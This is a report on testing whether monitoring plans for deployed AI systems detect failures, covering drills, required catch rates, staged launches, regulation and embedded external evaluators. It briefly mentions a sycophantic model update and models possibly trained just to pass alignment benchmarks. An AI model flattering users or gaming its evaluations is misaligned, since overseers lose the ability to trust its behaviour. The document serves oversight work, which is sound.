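The response took 4 hours and 42 minutes, during which the live assistant would have held about 196,000 conversations. A faster monitor could have saved at most eight minutes. If the deputy had been allowed to switch off medical answers, the fault would have ended at about 04:22, after about 92,000 conversations.

The plan should therefore name someone for every hour of the week who can stop the system without asking anyone else, and a substitute for that person. It should also specify how much of the system that person may stop. Someone who gets a single alert at four in the morning is more likely to switch off one kind of answer than to shut down the whole assistant. For the diagnostic model, the head of radiology might have the authority, and the drill should check whether radiologists can read the day's 200 scans without the model.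 If they can't, the head of radiology may hesitate to stop it.

Testers should decide what to record before the drill starts. At a minimum, they should record when each step happened, each attempt to reach someone, who made each decision and what information they had. These simple facts are more useful than a single label for the cause. GAO found that the TSA's testers had to attribute every failure to a lack of knowledge, skill or commitment, and that the testers its auditors observed ruled out two of these and chose the third by default.

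A few drills give only rough figures. By the formula for injected faults, 12 successes in 12 drills support a success rate of only about 78%. Night and weekend drills should be counted separately, because ten good results on weekday mornings are weak evidence of how people will respond on a Saturday.

Somebody also has to fix the failures a drill reveals. TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses to the agency's process for resolving them, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. More recently, the inspector general completed another round of covert tests, but the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership (CBS News' *A security warning, buried*). Nearly five months after the report, the TSA had not formally responded. For each failure in a drill,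 the operator should name an owner and set a deadline the same week, then repeat the drill unannounced once the owner reports the problem fixed.

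## Deciding whether the plan is good enough to launch

A plan that catches 80% of failures may be good enough for answers that end mid-sentence but far too weak for wrong doses of medicine. An operator therefore needs a required catch rate for each severe failure, meaning the share of cases in which every step of detection must work, from log entry to timely response. It should write these rates down before anyone sees the test results, so that the team isn't tempted to set them just below what the plan achieved.

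### Setting the required catch rate

The requirement depends on four quantities:

- h, the harm the failure does each day
- T, the average number of days until staff stop a failure they catch
- L, the average number of days a missed failure lasts before it ends or an outsider discovers it
- H, the most harm the operator will accept from one failure, on average

If the plan catches a share q of these failures, then

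average harm per failure = h × [qT + (1 − q)L]

This stays within the limit H if

q ≥ (L − H/h) / (L − T)

H/h is the longest average time, in days, that the failure can be allowed to last. If staff take longer than that to stop the failures they catch, the plan is not good enough at any catch rate.

Suppose a new scanner lowers the diagnostic model's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85. With two diseased patients a day, the model misses an extra 0.1 cancers a day. If the hospital accepts at most ten extra missed cancers per failure, a failure can last at most 100 days on average. The sensitivity test described earlier needed 186 days, including the wait for biopsies, so a plan based on it would be too slow even if staff never missed an alarm. A CUSUM that used a second radiologist's readings instead of biopsies might take 80 days. If a missed failure would last a year, a plan based on this CUSUM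 would have to catch at least (365 − 100) / (365 − 80), or 93%, of such failures to keep the average within 100 days.

| Failure | Harm per day | Limit per failure | Time to stop it if caught | Duration if missed | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model misses more cancers | 0.1 cancers | 10 cancers | 80 days | 365 days | 93% |
| Chat assistant gives wrong doses | 500 people | 250 people | 2.4 hours | 5 days | 92% |
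| Chat assistant cuts answers short | 20,000 people | 100,000 people | 1 day | 7 days | 33% |

The limits in the third column are judgements about acceptable harm, so they can't be calculated. A hospital could ask patients' representatives to help set them. The limits should also reflect how often the failure is likely to happen, because a limit of ten missed cancers per failure allows 100 a year if the failure happens ten times a year.

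A plan meets the requirement only if the lower confidence bound on its detection rate, calculated from the tests, meets it. For the wrong doses, the plan would have to catch all 36 injected faults to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 92% of such faults.

### Combining the test results

Now suppose a criminal uses the chat assistant to write malicious code over many conversations, and attacks one new victim a day. Staff stop a campaign they catch after ten days on average, while a missed campaign lasts 60 days. If the operator will accept an average of 20 victims per campaign, the required catch rate is (60 − 20) / (60 − 10), or 80%. The tests gave these invented results:

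| Step | Result | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The logs record the campaign | 92 of 93 | 0.95 |
| A monitor flags it | 92 of 93 | 0.95 |
| A reviewer recognises it | 21 of 22 | 0.80 |
| Someone acts in time | 45 of 46 | 0.90 |

The product of the lower bounds is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 65%

This is below 80%, although the product of the observed rates is 91%. The plan may well be good enough, but the tests are too small to show that it is.

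The 65% also doesn't have 95% confidence. Each of the four bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high could be as much as 20%, or at most 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) if the tests are independent. The bounds therefore guarantee only about 80% confidence in the 65%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the product, testers can divide the 5% equally among the four steps and calculate each bound with 98.75% confidence. The bounds then fall to about 0.93, 0.93, 0.74 and 0.87, and their product falls to 56%.

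Both products are probably pessimistic, because they assume that all four steps are at their lowest plausible values at once. Testing the whole chain together avoids this problem. If a red team runs 14 such campaigns and staff stop all 14 in time, that result supports a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. The test can also reveal failures between steps, such as a reviewer who recognises the danger but writes a note too vague to act on.

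### Launch, stage, strengthen or delay

Suppose ten such campaigns would start in the first 90 days after a full launch. At 20 victims per campaign, the operator's limit is 200 victims in total. The table uses the cautious catch rates.

| Option | Catch rate supported | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone now | 65% | 275 |
| Launch to 5% of users now | 65% | 14 |
| Install a perfect monitor, then launch to everyone | 68% | 258 |
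| Raise the bounds for reviewers and responders to 0.95, then launch to everyone | 81% | 193 |
| Delay for 90 days without other changes | 65% | 0 until launch, then 275 |

A stronger monitor would barely help, because the weakest evidence concerns the reviewers and responders. Larger tests might raise the bounds for both groups without any change to the plan. If reviewers recognise about 95% of campaigns, a larger test could show it, though they would have to recognise 92 of 93 planted cases to support a bound of 0.95. At one planted case a day, that test would take about three months. Delaying the launch makes sense if the operator uses the time for such tests, but waiting alone would not improve the plan.

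In this example, the best choice is to launch to 5% of users, run the larger tests during those three months, and open the assistant to everyone if the tests succeed. The average campaign would still exceed the limit of 20 victims during the first stage, so the operator would have to accept that in advance to keep the total number of victims much lower. The operator should also choose the 5% at random from a waiting list, because if anyone can join at once, people who plan to misuse the assistant may join first.

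A staged launch works particularly well for faults that affect users at random. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a day, they need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, whether the system handles 50,000 conversations a day or a million. In those 30 days, the failure occurs about 150 times at the smaller volume and 3,000 times at the larger one.

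When misuse is rare, a first stage without alerts is almost no evidence that the monitoring works. The operator would expect an average of only 0.5 misuse campaigns in 90 days, so a month without alerts is no reason to expand. The operator should move to the next stage only when results from planted cases and drills in the live service have met the requirement. The plan should also state what would return the launch to the previous stage, such as staff learning of a campaign only through a victim's complaint.

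The diagnostic model needs a different approach, because if it read only 20 of the 200 daily scans, evidence about its sensitivity would accumulate ten times more slowly. The model could instead read all 200 while radiologists work without seeing its output, as Google's model did at the London screening sites. This gives the monitors realistic data at no added risk to patients, but the hospital won't learn whether radiologists become careless once they see the model's answers.

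### When to test again

A pass applies only to the system, monitors and staff that were tested. Some later changes invalidate it even if the AI model has not changed.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or access to new tools | New failures appear, or the logs omit the new actions | The failure list, then injected faults for the severe rows |
| New classifier, grader or threshold | Misses or false alarms increase | Monitor tests, including harmless cases |
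| Twice as many users | About 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000 | Planted alerts and drills at the new workload |
| New hospital, scanner or patient group | The monitor compares data with the wrong reference sample | Simulated data shifts |
| Shorter storage of logs | Staff can no longer connect conversations | The coverage check and slow misuse scenarios |
| New reviewers or escalation rules | People judge the same alert differently | Planted alerts and written cases |

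Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that even an unchanged AI system can perform differently from one hospital to another, because patients, equipment and working habits differ. An alert that helps staff in one hospital may be a nuisance that staff ignore in another. A vendor that tested its plan at one large teaching hospital therefore hasn't tested it for a small rural one, where there may be nobody free to investigate an alarm.

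A test's results should also expire, perhaps after a year, because users and patients change even when the operator changes nothing. After a small change, the operator can repeat only the affected steps and then recalculate the product.

### What regulators require

Regulators generally require a monitoring plan, incident reports or both. None of the AI and medical device rules below sets a minimum detection rate.

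The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to monitor. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring system must be proportionate to the risks and based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The article doesn't require providers to show that their plan would detect a failure, so a plausible but untested plan could satisfy it, though one with 20 measures of server speed would be hard to defend.

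The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The diagnostic model would fall into the second group. A general chat assistant is not automatically high-risk, so Article 72 may not apply to it.

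Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025, and listed early detection of risks as one of the article's aims. Providers generally have 15 days to report after they become aware of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. Article 73 depends on good detection but can't ensure it, because a provider with poor monitoring becomes aware of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

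The EU has had a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models since July 2025. Developers who sign it commit to monitor these models after release, give independent evaluators access for that purpose, and report serious incidents. They can largely choose their own monitoring methods.

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer's surveillance plan to include indicators and threshold values, and methods for recognising a statistically significant increase in incidents. A reviewer could use those details to calculate how long the plan would take to raise an alarm, but the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to test the plan by injecting a fault.

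In the US, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices describe how they will monitor performance. Under its guidance on change control plans, a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes to an AI device and the tests it will run on each. The manufacturer could include tests of the monitors in that plan, so that it specifies which ones to repeat after an update. Neither guidance document is binding.

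The FDA also has an older power that comes closer to requiring evidence that a plan would work. It can order surveillance of certain higher-risk devices, and must then decide whether the manufacturer's plan will produce useful data that can reveal unforeseen harm. However, the FDA can make this decision from documents alone.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, uses its AI Airlock programme to try out approaches to regulation with a few products at a time. One pilot involved a service that monitors AI tools in hospitals. The programme can help the regulator learn what to ask for, but it doesn't impose a test on other manufacturers.

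California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers generally have to report these incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law makes the framework's commitments public and enforceable, but a developer can monitor as promised and still miss most failures.

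A law can require more. DORA, for example, requires some financial firms to undergo unannounced red-team attacks on their live systems. AI operators have no equivalent duty to test whether their staff would notice misuse.

### The 9% figure

In slides for a talk, Dolin and colleagues claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a post-deployment surveillance plan. They attribute the figure to "a recent review" without naming it. The source is probably a 2024 review of 692 AI devices by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, which Price cites for its findings on missing patient data. That review found that 9.0% of the devices' approval documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

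The other 91% of devices may still have had monitoring plans. A manufacturer could monitor complaints and error rates under a written plan without running a prospective study, and the documents the FDA publishes may leave the plan out. But the 9% figure does suggest that for most devices, a hospital can't learn from the public record how well the manufacturer would notice a decline.

Hospitals may also lack the figures they need to do the job themselves. Price cites a study of 903 authorised devices, which found that performance was reported separately by sex for fewer than one in three and by age for fewer than one in four. Without a figure from before launch, a hospital can't tell whether the diagnostic model has become worse for older women or was never good for them.

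### Who judges the evidence

The operator's own staff know the system best and can repeat a test the same week. They are also under pressure to launch, as OpenAI was when it gave good metrics more weight than its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. One safeguard is to give the final decision on monitoring to someone who isn't responsible for the product's sales or launch date.

For many medical devices sold in the EU, a notified body must also approve the product. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate to check manufacturers. They review technical documentation, including surveillance plans, and can refuse a certificate. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which mostly examines documents and procedures. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems outside regulated products don't need a notified body's approval, because the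 provider may assess its own compliance.

AI developers have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need this access because the risk from a model depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. An outsider who tests only the finished model can't see either.

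In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms.

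| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

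These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. But even when an evaluator has the right to publish, readers can be left with little evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If the same happened with a monitoring plan, the public might learn that METR considered the plan adequate but not how many attacks the plan had missed.

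Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Its published terms don't give it the power to stop a launch, as a notified body can, so it depends on the committee or public pressure to make OpenAI act on its findings.

Critics think assessors have too little access at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. That would be a serious gap in a review of monitoring, because messages between on-call staff may be the best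 record of which alerts they ignore. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The companies also choose their assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Paying evaluators can also give companies influence over them. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators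 should see or how they should report it.

Some delay before publication is reasonable for a monitoring plan. OpenAI published principles for assessors in September that include time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed deadline would prevent the company from using a repair as a reason never to publish.

### Should proof of detection be a condition of launch?

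People who oppose such a condition can argue that delaying the launch also harms patients. Suppose the diagnostic model helps radiologists find one cancer a week that they would otherwise miss. A 90-day delay for more tests would then mean about 13 missed cancers. If the scanner fault went unnoticed for 90 days, it would cause nine. The delay could therefore harm more patients than the fault would, especially since the fault may never happen.

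Good plans would also often fail the test. A plan that catches 91% of campaigns has only a 27% chance of catching 14 out of 14, the result needed to show that it catches at least 80%. The operator would need to run roughly 70 full campaigns to give this plan an 80% chance of passing. A large laboratory could afford that, but a small company with a useful medical tool might give up.

Companies might also build their plans to pass the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Similarly, a team that knows which faults the regulator will inject can tune its monitor's thresholds to them, and the resulting certificate might make everyone less watchful. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage,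 so a legal test written now could lock in a poor method for years.

Supporters of a launch condition reply that live data don't show what a plan misses, so the operator may never learn that a bad plan needs correcting. A company that invests in better detection may also look less safe than its competitors because it has more incidents to report. A test before launch removes that disadvantage, because every company's plan must be tested against failures that someone else has counted.

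They can add that the necessary evidence often takes little effort to gather. OpenAI could have run a few hundred prompts before releasing its sycophantic update, and a single night-time drill can reveal that nobody on duty is authorized to switch the system off. More demanding tests, such as 70 red-team campaigns, are needed only for the few failures that could do grave harm. Cotra also observes that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that others can verify. An example would be "We catch at least 80% of these campaigns, within ten days on average", which an outside assessor could try to disprove.

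The two sides disagree mainly about whether a test result predicts live performance and whether the operator can undo the harm if the prediction is wrong. The sceptics have good evidence on the first point, because a detector can do much better on injected faults than on natural ones, as Codex did. That is a reason to have outsiders choose the faults and keep them secret, but it hardly justifies relying on a plan that hasn't been tested on any.

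The second point is a reason not to apply one rule to every failure. A staged launch is enough for answers that end mid-sentence, because the operator can fix the fault and apologise. Wrong doses or help with an attack may do permanent harm, so the case for evidence before a full launch is much stronger. Delay also does less harm than it first appears if the operator can serve some users, or run the model silently, while the tests continue.

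A regulator could start without a pass mark and require each operator to submit the measured catch rate for every severe failure, the number of trials, and the name of whoever chose the test cases. The Commission's template for Article 72 could include a column for each.
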